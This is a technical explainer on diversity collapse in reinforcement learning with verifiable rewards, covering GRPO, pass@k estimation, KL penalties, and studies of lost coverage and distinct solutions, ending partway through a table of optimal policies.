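# Diversity collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: why binary rewards leave the optimum undetermined

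## Background: training on right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. A model trained this way usually beats its base model (the model before this training) when each gets one try at a problem, but when each gets a few hundred tries, the base model often solves more problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems. On held-out problems, its accuracy on a single try rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, while the share it solved within 256 tries fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent.

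### The policy, the verifier and the objective

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a complete answer gives the probability of that answer. For a given prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers y, called the policy and written π(y | x). An answer here means everything the model writes, including the working, so two solutions that reach 42 by different routes are two answers. Two solutions that differ only by a comma are also two answers, though that difference seldom matters. In its analysis of how training changes the policy, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses one symbol for a whole cluster of solutions with the same strategy.

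The verifier is a program that reads the prompt and the answer and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. In mathematics it usually compares the final result with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against unit tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) also includes checks on constraints such as output format. Comparing mathematical expressions by program is error-prone, so *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite its problems to have integer answers. For example, a problem whose answer was (a + √b)/c was changed to ask for a + b + c. Because this kind of verifier ignores the working, it accepts a lucky guess as well as a sound derivation.

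All the answers that the verifier accepts for a prompt make up the correct set. The success probability J is the total probability that the policy gives to this set:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x), summed over every y in the correct set

RLVR maximises J, averaged over the training prompts. Because the reward is always 1 or 0, J is also the expected reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt has five possible answers. The first three are correct, and the base model gives the five answers probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Then J is 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.50. Dividing the first three probabilities by 0.50 gives shares of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 among the correct answers. Moving 0.10 of probability from the second answer to the third changes these shares but leaves J at 0.50.

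### REINFORCE

Raising J by gradient ascent requires its derivative with respect to the model's parameters, and the sum runs over far more answers than anyone could list. An identity gets round this: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting it turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the policy itself:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π

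Here R is the verifier's mark. The formula leads to REINFORCE, a training method Williams published in 1992. The trainer samples an answer and runs the verifier, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that answer more probable if the mark is 1, or leaves them unchanged if it is 0. Incorrect answers therefore lose probability only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one.

*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average but noisy, and that the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. Any b that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the expected value of ∇ log π is zero. With the baseline, a correct answer has weight 1 − b and an incorrect one −b, so the update directly lowers the probability of incorrect answers. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method,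 trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with scores from a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the method popular, later used it with right-or-wrong rewards. One round of GRPO works as follows.

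1. Take a prompt and sample a group of complete answers, called rollouts, from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt, *DAPO* 16, and Yue and colleagues 8.
2. Run the verifier on each rollout to get rewards r₁, r₂ and so on.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
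4. Change the parameters so that rollouts with positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with negative advantage less probable. Then start again with the updated policy.

The fourth step includes a safeguard from PPO. Trainers often make several parameter updates from one batch of rollouts, which moves the policy away from the snapshot that produced them. GRPO therefore multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, usually per token, and clips this ratio to a range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token's ratio leaves this range in the direction its advantage favours, moving the token's probability further in that direction does not increase the objective.

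If 2 of the 8 rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Mroueh gives the general formula. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the advantage is +√((1 − p)/p) for correct rollouts and −√(p/(1 − p)) for incorrect ones. With 6 of 8 correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. A correct rollout therefore gets three times as much weight on a problem the model solves 25% of the time as on one it solves 75% of the time.

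Within a group, however, all correct rollouts get the same advantage. One of the two correct rollouts in the example might use a standard method that the model produces nine times in ten, and the other a derivation that it produces once in a thousand. Both get +1.73, because the formula depends only on the rollout's own mark and the marks of its group. Lochab and colleagues conclude that GRPO inherits this property from J, which also treats all correct answers equally.

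When all 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 1 and every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementers either define the advantage as zero or add a small constant to the denominator. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the objective is then constant and its gradient is zero, whatever the parameters. The same is true when all 8 rollouts are incorrect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in experiments on 190 problems, each of which a small mathematics model had solved in either all or none of 512 rollouts. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the term that ties the policy to its starting point dominated the updates.

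Such groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the answers in a group of 8 are all right or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1 percent at p = 0.5 and about 66 percent at p = 0.95 or p = 0.05, so most of the learning comes from problems of medium difficulty. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run on a task that the model could not do at all. The reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps, and the model learned nothing. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts with all-correct groups kept growing during training. Its system discards both all-correct and all-wrong groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

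The all-correct case matters most for the variety of answers. Eight correct rollouts produce a zero gradient whether they all use the same method or eight different ones. Updates on other prompts can still change how the policy answers this prompt, but the prompt's own rewards can no longer help bring back a lost method.

### Pass@k and coverage

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem with success probability J, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − J)^k, which rises quickly towards 1 as k grows unless J is close to zero. Pass@k at large k is called coverage, and is roughly the fraction of problems the model can solve given many tries.

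A hypothetical example with two problems reproduces the opening puzzle. The base model solves each problem on 10 percent of tries, while the trained model solves the first on 90 percent of tries and never solves the second. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 45 percent of the problems on average, compared with 10 percent for the base model. With 64 tries per problem, the base model solves 99.9 percent on average and the trained model solves 50 percent.

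Pass@k depends on the success probability J, but not on how that probability is divided among correct answers. A policy that always gives the same correct answer to each problem would score 100 percent at every k. Concentrating on a few correct answers to a problem therefore does not lower coverage on that problem. Coverage falls when the success probability on some problem drops to almost zero. Concentration could cause this indirectly, perhaps because the method the policy stopped using on one problem was the only one that worked on another.

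Drawing just k answers per problem and checking whether any is correct gives a very noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed the estimator now in general use. It draws a larger number n of answers, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the proportion of all possible k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct out of 8 and k = 4, it is 15/70, and the estimate is 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed accuracy of 0.25 straight into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and because the formula curves downward in J, the bias runs towards values that are too low.

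They drew 200 answers per problem for values of k up to 100. Yue and colleagues use the same estimator but draw as many answers per problem as the largest k on each curve. At that k, a problem counts as solved if any of its answers is correct, so one correct answer in 1,024 counts as much as a thousand.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied answers help when only one has to be correct.

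### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters because the first distribution weights the average. In the five-answer example, suppose training turns the base model into the policy (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), one of the candidates Dymetman compares. With natural logarithms, KL(policy, base) is 1.22, mostly from the third answer, whose probability rose from 0.18 to 0.88. KL(base, policy) is 1.72, mostly from the two incorrect answers, whose probabilities each fell from 0.25 to 0.01.

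When a policy is meant to match some target, KL(policy, target) is called the reverse KL and KL(target, policy) the forward KL. The two can differ drastically. Suppose the target is the base model with its incorrect answers removed and the rest rescaled, (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), and the policy is the untrained base model. The forward KL is log 2 ≈ 0.69, since the target gives each correct answer exactly twice the policy's probability. The reverse KL is infinite, because the policy gives 0.25 to an answer that has probability zero under the target. Dymetman points out that the reverse KL to such a target is always infinite for ordinary language models, since they give every possible text at least some probability.

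The KL penalty puts a divergence of this kind into the training objective:

J(π) − β KL(π, base model)

The policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, so this is the reverse KL with the base model as target. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base model, and β = 0 recovers the plain REINFORCE objective. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. With that weight, the policy in the example would incur a penalty of about 0.05 for a gain of 0.48 in success probability. Computing the KL exactly would also require summing over too many answers, so GRPO estimates it from the sampled tokens. If u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate is u − log u − 1, which is never negative and is correct on average.

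Many recent recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* argues that it is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leave it out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), however, keeps a penalty towards the frozen initial model. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without any penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, with errors rising during training. But those models started from scratch, and the penalty tied them to a recent snapshot of themselves, so the result is more about training stability than about staying close to a base model. There is a separate dispute over which correct answers the penalty favours when it is present.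 When β is zero, the objective contains no reference to the base model, which affects the outcome only by supplying the initial parameters.

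## What has been measured, and whether the loss is real

Training on right-or-wrong rewards could cause two kinds of loss. The model might solve fewer problems than before when given many tries, which lowers pass@k at large k. Or it might solve the same problems in fewer ways, which pass@k does not measure. Researchers have measured both, and so far the evidence for the second is stronger.

### Pass@k before and after training

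Yue and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of pass@k. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. They compared each model with a version that another group had trained with GRPO, and added two strong models trained with other recipes, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to a set of 30 competition problems (AIME 2024). They sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

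The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than the trained model at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 percent ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 and also lost their lead. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, at 7B and 14B, and on mathematics problems with images, at 7B.

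In the group's own experiments, coverage, measured by pass@256, fell clearly in the long training run but hardly at all in the short ones. The long run used 2,000 problems and lasted 450 steps. After 150 steps, held-out pass@1 had reached 25.1 percent, while pass@256 had fallen by less than one point, to 68.3. By step 300, pass@256 was down to 66.6. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@256 first rose from 96.2 to 97.2, then ended at 95.4. The group also compared six training algorithms, using the 150-step checkpoint for GRPO. Pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three of the six algorithms matched the base model or slightly exceeded it.

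A trained model usually has more peaked token probabilities, so its answers vary less at the same sampling temperature. To test whether this alone explains the crossing, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability) matched the base model's. The trained model did slightly better at large k but still scored below the base model.

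Averages also don't show which problems a model gains and loses. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made this kind of comparison between eight trained models and the models they started from. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per mathematics problem in most comparisons, and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. The counts below are numbers of problems.

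| Trained model | Size | Both solve it | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
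| OLMo-2 (mathematics only, 256 tries) | 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR (mathematics with images) | 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Chance cannot plausibly explain 163 losses against 36 gains, but it could explain Phi-4's 23 against 16, since a fair coin tossed 39 times would split at least that unevenly about one time in three. The losses are also a small share of the problems the starting models could solve, between 1 and 3 percent for the 7B and 14B language models and 6 or 7 percent for the ProRL models. A model may still be able to solve a problem counted as one it "cannot solve", because 4,096 failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a success rate of up to about 0.07 percent.

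The loss of coverage seems to depend on how a model is trained, not only on whether its accuracy rises. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once by supervised imitation of worked solutions and once with the DAPO recipe. With 256 tries, the supervised model matched or beat the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model fell below it on four. On Minerva the DAPO model led with one try (40.8 against 36.0 percent) and trailed with 256 (55.2 against 66.9). The comparison is not quite even, since worked solutions contain far more information than a mark of right or wrong.

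*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, using the same kind of verifier reward and the same amount of computation for both. Evolution strategies makes 32 copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies with the verifier. It then moves the model along the average of the noise vectors, weighted by each copy's standardized score. After training on GSM8K, GRPO ended below the starting model at both k = 16 and k = 32 in 15 of 18 comparisons across three models of 1.5B to 7B parameters. On average, evolution strategies gained less than GRPO at k = 1 but also improved on the starting model at k = 16 and k = 32. Both methods used the same kind of reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

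That study uses small sampling budgets, however, and its running example is GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99 percent. A model whose pass@16 drops on this test has probably begun to repeat one wrong option, which is a real change in behaviour but weak evidence of lost ability.

### Counting distinct correct solutions

To count different solutions, researchers need tasks where a program can tell one correct solution from another. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of such tasks called ModeBench. It covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, short Python programs, algebra and a planning task with ingredients. For each correct answer, the verifier also returns a label that identifies the solution, which they call its mode. If q_c is the share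 of the success probability J that goes to solution c, two measures are available:

distinct@K = Σ [1 − (1 − J q_c)^K]

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Both sums run over the correct solutions. Distinct@K is the expected number of different correct solutions among K answers. PCMD (pairwise correct-mode diversity) is the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers are different solutions. PCMD is 0 if every correct answer is the same solution and 1 − 1/m if correct answers are split equally among m solutions.

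Distinct@8 and PCMD can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves a puzzle on 2 percent of tries, with its successes split evenly between two solutions. The trained model solves it on 90 percent of tries, and 95 percent of those successes are the same solution. Distinct@8 rises from 0.15 to 1.31 because the base model seldom succeeds at all. PCMD falls from 0.50 to about 0.10 because it depends only on each solution's share of the correct answers.

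d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five domains with three objectives (GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL), repeating each run with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. Smaller models showed the same pattern. The exact counts depend on what one treats as different, though. Some of the Python problems have answers that come in pairs of complementary divisors, and when the group counted each pair as one solution, a gap of 0.43 solutions per problem between two trained models shrank to 0.08.

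Entropy is a poor substitute for such counting. Wu and colleagues found that in some models, average token-level entropy rose after training while the final answers became more concentrated.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, asked where in an answer the variety disappears. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A solver can list every solution, treating reordered sums and products as the same. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, drew 320 answers to each of 150 held-out puzzles at successive checkpoints, and measured the share of listed solutions that appeared. They did the same with 135 puzzles for a public series of GRPO checkpoints.

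Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose from 0.05 to 0.29, while the share of solutions found fell from 0.34 to 0.11. In the GRPO series, pass@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.43 and the share fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Neither comparison starts from the base model. In the PPO run, the base model almost never produced an answer in a valid format, and its share of solutions found was only 0.10, slightly lower than at step 275. Like distinct@K, this share depends on the success probability, so an early checkpoint is a more sensible starting point. But the comparison then shows a loss during training, after an initial gain, rather than a loss relative to the base model.

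Some of the fall came from puzzles that the model stopped solving altogether. At step 275, it could no longer solve 33 of the 91 puzzles it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 tries each, and it solved no new ones. On the 58 puzzles that both checkpoints solved, the share of solutions found still fell from 0.56 to 0.29, a drop that pass@k at a large budget does not show.

To locate the change, Zhou and Li took correct solutions from the solver and compared the probabilities that an early and a late checkpoint gave to each token. In the PPO run, tokens up to the first operator became about 90 times less probable (geometric mean), while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less probable. The GRPO series had a similar imbalance. The model had largely stopped beginning these solutions, but once it had begun one, it continued almost as readily as before.

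Zhou and Li then gave the model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and had it complete the solution. Without a supplied opening, the late PPO checkpoint produced a correct solution that began with the designated opening on 1.8 percent of tries. With the opening supplied, it succeeded on 21.2 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for the checkpoint at step 50. An opening known to work is a hint, but the late checkpoint's success rate was still about three times the 7.0 percent expected by chance, which Zhou and Li calculated by enumerating possible continuations. They also picked out 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 tries at step 275. When they supplied these, the late checkpoint finished correctly on 53 percent of tries and the early one on 48 percent. So training had preserved the model's ability to complete these solutions, and perhaps improved it,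 but the policy gave almost no probability to their first step.

Countdown exaggerates the role of the opening because only 6 to 10 tokens follow it, compared with hundreds in ordinary mathematics. On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had found but the trained model no longer produced. Starting from one of these, the trained model reached a correct answer on 85 percent of tries on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500.

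On ordinary mathematics, the same study separates the two losses most clearly. It compared 7B models on six benchmarks with 64 tries per problem. The last column shows how often a model's answers used different calculation sequences.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5 after GRPO | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.444 |
| OLMo-3 after supervised training | 0.447 | 0.781 | 0.770 |
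| OLMo-3 after preference training | 0.508 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| OLMo-3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 0.763 |

In the Qwen pair, pass@64 did not fall, but the variety of calculations dropped by more than two fifths. A 14B pair showed the same pattern, with pass@64 at 0.774 before and after training. The measure of variety includes incorrect answers, so some of the drop may be a loss of varied mistakes. This doubt does not apply to one GSM8K problem that Zhou and Li examined closely. The task is to find how many cookies someone baked last year, given what remains this year, either by working backwards from the remainder or by setting up an equation. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never worked backwards in 64 answers, and used the equation in 53 of them.

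The OLMo-3 rows show neither loss. In this series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, RLVR came after two other training stages. RLVR raised pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828 and left the variety of calculations almost unchanged, so diversity collapse is common under RLVR but not inevitable.

### The objection that large k rewards lucky guesses

The main dispute over the pass@k results is about how much one correct answer among a thousand is worth. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random in this range has a pass@1 of 0.1 percent, but its pass@1,024 is 64 percent and its pass@8,192 is nearly 100 percent. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a problem fails it at every k. A base model could therefore overtake a trained one on AIME merely because its wrong answers are more varied.

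Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the training does improve reasoning. They say pass@k doesn't capture the improvement because base models often reach the right result through inaccurate or incomplete reasoning, and pass@k counts those answers as correct. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the standard pass@k estimator but counts an answer only if both the result and the chain of thought (CoT, the written working) are correct. Suppose a model gives 1,024 answers to a problem, 8 with the right number and only 1 of those with sound working. At K = 128, its pass@K on this problem is 66 percent and its CoT-Pass@K is 12.5 percent.

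An 8B language model judged the solutions because there were too many to check by hand. It checked each solution several times, and results were reported under three rules: at least one check must approve the solution, a majority must, or all must. The test compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model catches up with the trained one as k grows. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The lead was largest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model cannot have memorised its answers. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

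Wen and colleagues also explain how a verifier that checks only the final result could still improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right result with probability α, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. Let p be the fraction of answers with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is then proportional to (1 − p)(α − β) for answers with sound reasoning and to −p(α − β) for the others. So each update tends to make sound reasoning more common, unless unsound reasoning gives the right result at least as often. If the argument is correct, some of the coverage lost in training came from lucky guesses, and losing it does no harm.

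The judge is the weak point, because any metric that needs only one success in 1,024 tries magnifies rare errors. A judge that wrongly approves 2 percent of flawed solutions will approve at least one of a hundred flawed solutions that reach the right answer 87 percent of the time. This error would mostly favour the base model, so it cannot explain the trained model's lead. Wrongly rejecting sound solutions could explain it. Wen and colleagues require the working to be complete as well as accurate, so a judge may reject a sound solution for being short, and a base model tends to write short solutions.

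Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, deal with guessing without a judge. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the fraction of problems on which at least a share τ of a model's answers are correct. Take model A, which solves every problem on half its tries, and model B, which always solves half the problems and never the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At τ = 0.2, A covers all the problems and B half of them, while at τ = 0.8, A covers none and B still half. Writing G(τ) for Cover@τ, they prove that

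pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, from τ = 0 to 1

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. With k = 1 the weights are equal. With k = 1,024, more than 99 percent of the weight lies below τ = 0.005, which means that the result depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds.

Their guessing example is a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem when given 8,192 tries. On a harder version of the set, it still beat the trained models at very large k. It also covered many problems at τ below 0.01, but most of that coverage was gone at τ = 0.025. Across five kinds of problem that differed from the training problems, the base model covered 14.9 percent at τ = 0.2 and 1.1 percent at τ = 0.8, compared with 22.7 percent and 12.0 percent after GRPO.

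These numbers are more useful to someone who wants a dependable model. They do not settle whether training removes abilities, because a threshold of 0.2 excludes both lucky guesses and sound derivations that the model finds once in 500 tries. The dispute is about those rare derivations.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved, but on fewer than 5 percent of tries. The base model had at least one solution with sound working for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without working, which left 18. Among the hardest problems that each model had solved, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 (they set a seventh aside as unclear) and the trained model for 4 of 6. These results are compatible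 with the finding that many of a base model's correct answers are lucky, since a problem needs only one sound solution to count. The results do conflict with the persistent gap that Wen and colleagues report on AIME, and checking a handful of problems on a 7B model cannot resolve that conflict.

Programming tasks provide a better test, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there. On a run of 51 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, losing four and gaining one. However, Wen and colleagues recount that the AceReason-Nemotron team reported significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on a later edition of LiveCodeBench, and concluded that the base model had been guessing. Wu and colleagues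 tested the 7B model of that family on all their non-mathematical tasks, including code, and counted 23 gains and 47 losses.

The objection that a right answer may rest on wrong working doesn't apply to Countdown either, because any expression that equals the target is a solution, however the model found it. On this task, pass@256 still fell from 0.750 to 0.621 between the early and late checkpoints in Zhou and Li's GRPO series. Formal proofs would be an even stricter test, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, but neither Yue and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues included them.

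Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7B model, trained on solutions written by a stronger model, stayed well above its base model over the whole pass@k curve. Its lead at large k would be hard to explain if pass@k there measured little more than the variety of a model's guesses.

### Longer and broader training

Another reply to the pass@k results, best known from NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), suggests that earlier experiments stayed within one domain, usually mathematics, and stopped before the models could explore. ProRL trains a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, logic puzzles and other tasks. It keeps GRPO stable over a long run by loosening the clipping range, discarding groups with identical rewards and applying a KL penalty whose reference model it periodically replaces.

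Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, used ProRL as their main test case and found that it really did extend coverage. On three families of puzzles, including one that involves colouring graphs of 20 vertices, ProRL kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of tries. Version 2 solved 39 problems outside mathematics that the starting model never solved, which made up 3.6 percent of version 2's successes there. In mathematics it solved 9 such problems, or 0.7 percent of its successes.

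More often, ProRL reduced the number of tries the model needed for problems it could already solve. On another graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96 percent of the problems in one try and its starting model solved 12 percent, but both solved all of them with 2,048 tries. On some tasks, the ProRL model did worse than the starting model when both had many tries. In a puzzle about counting legs, it solved 28 percent of the problems with one try, compared with 4 percent for the starting model, but with 1,024 tries it solved 30 percent and the starting model solved 40 percent. On AIME 2024 with 8,192 tries, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems and version 1 of ProRL solved 25, though random guessing could solve nearly all 30 with that many tries. Across all the tasks, version 2 lost more than three problems for each one it gained. Long and varied training can therefore add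 new abilities, but in this case it did not prevent the losses.

In such results, "new" often means only that a model failed a problem once before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B mathematics model, always taking the most probable token, got wrong before RLVR and right after it. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times per problem, and it was right on 23.5 percent of single tries. The study found that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning, alongside a much larger gain from better formatting.

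*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion, which is that problems a model could not solve within a large number of tries must become solvable within the same number. Ordinary RLVR seldom meets this criterion because a group of answers that are all wrong gives no learning signal. Training on such problems therefore needs additional structure, such as a curriculum that leads up to them. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the compatible view that reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model more consistent where it already succeeds, and that new behaviour is more likely on problems at the edge of its competence.

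### Model sizes and the frontier models of 2026

The before-and-after comparisons above cover models from 0.5B to 32B parameters, but the evidence for the largest models is thin. At 32B, it consists of pass@k curves for a few Qwen2.5 models. The counts of distinct solutions only go up to 3B, or 14B if the calculation sequences are included.

Researchers have measured concentration in much larger models, but only in the versions that companies offer. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the first three difficulty levels of ModeBench. After correction for formatting, the models solved nearly all the problems. Their average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly equivalent to having only 1.2 to 1.5 equally likely solutions per problem. One open model with fewer than 2 billion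 parameters had a PCMD of 0.57, although it was right on only 27 percent of the problems.

On the hardest of the three graph-colouring levels, GPT-5.6 Sol answered eight times per problem, and all 1,024 answers were correct. Two answers to the same problem gave the same colouring 95 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent if the answers were spread evenly over the valid colourings. Even with 512 tries per problem, it found on average only 1.7 different colourings at that level, and in the Python domain only between 1.3 and 3.8 solutions out of several hundred. It did better in the ingredient-planning task, where it found 5 to 7 of the 16 or 17 known solutions.

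The prompt accounts for some of this concentration. When the group removed hints about the order of operations from the algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 gave more varied solutions. Turning off explicit reasoning increased variety in Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 but reduced it in GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests cover only finished models, which have been through several kinds of training, so they cannot show how much of the concentration comes from reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards.

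## Why a right-or-wrong reward has infinitely many best policies

The success probability J is the sum of the probabilities a policy gives to the correct answers, so it can never exceed 1. It equals 1 whenever the policy gives every incorrect answer a probability of zero, however it divides its probability among the correct ones. Two correct answers are enough for infinitely many best policies, because any split between them, such as 100 percent and 0 percent or 99 percent and 1 percent, makes J equal 1. Lochab et al. and Dymetman both start from this fact and conclude that J alone cannot determine which of these policies a model ends up with.

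### Three of the best policies

In Dymetman's five-answer example, answers 1 to 3 are correct, and the base model gives them a total probability of 0.50. The table compares the base model with three policies that never give an incorrect answer. PCMD is again the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers differ.

| Policy | Probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | J | PCMD | KL(policy, base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
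| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Single-answer policy | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
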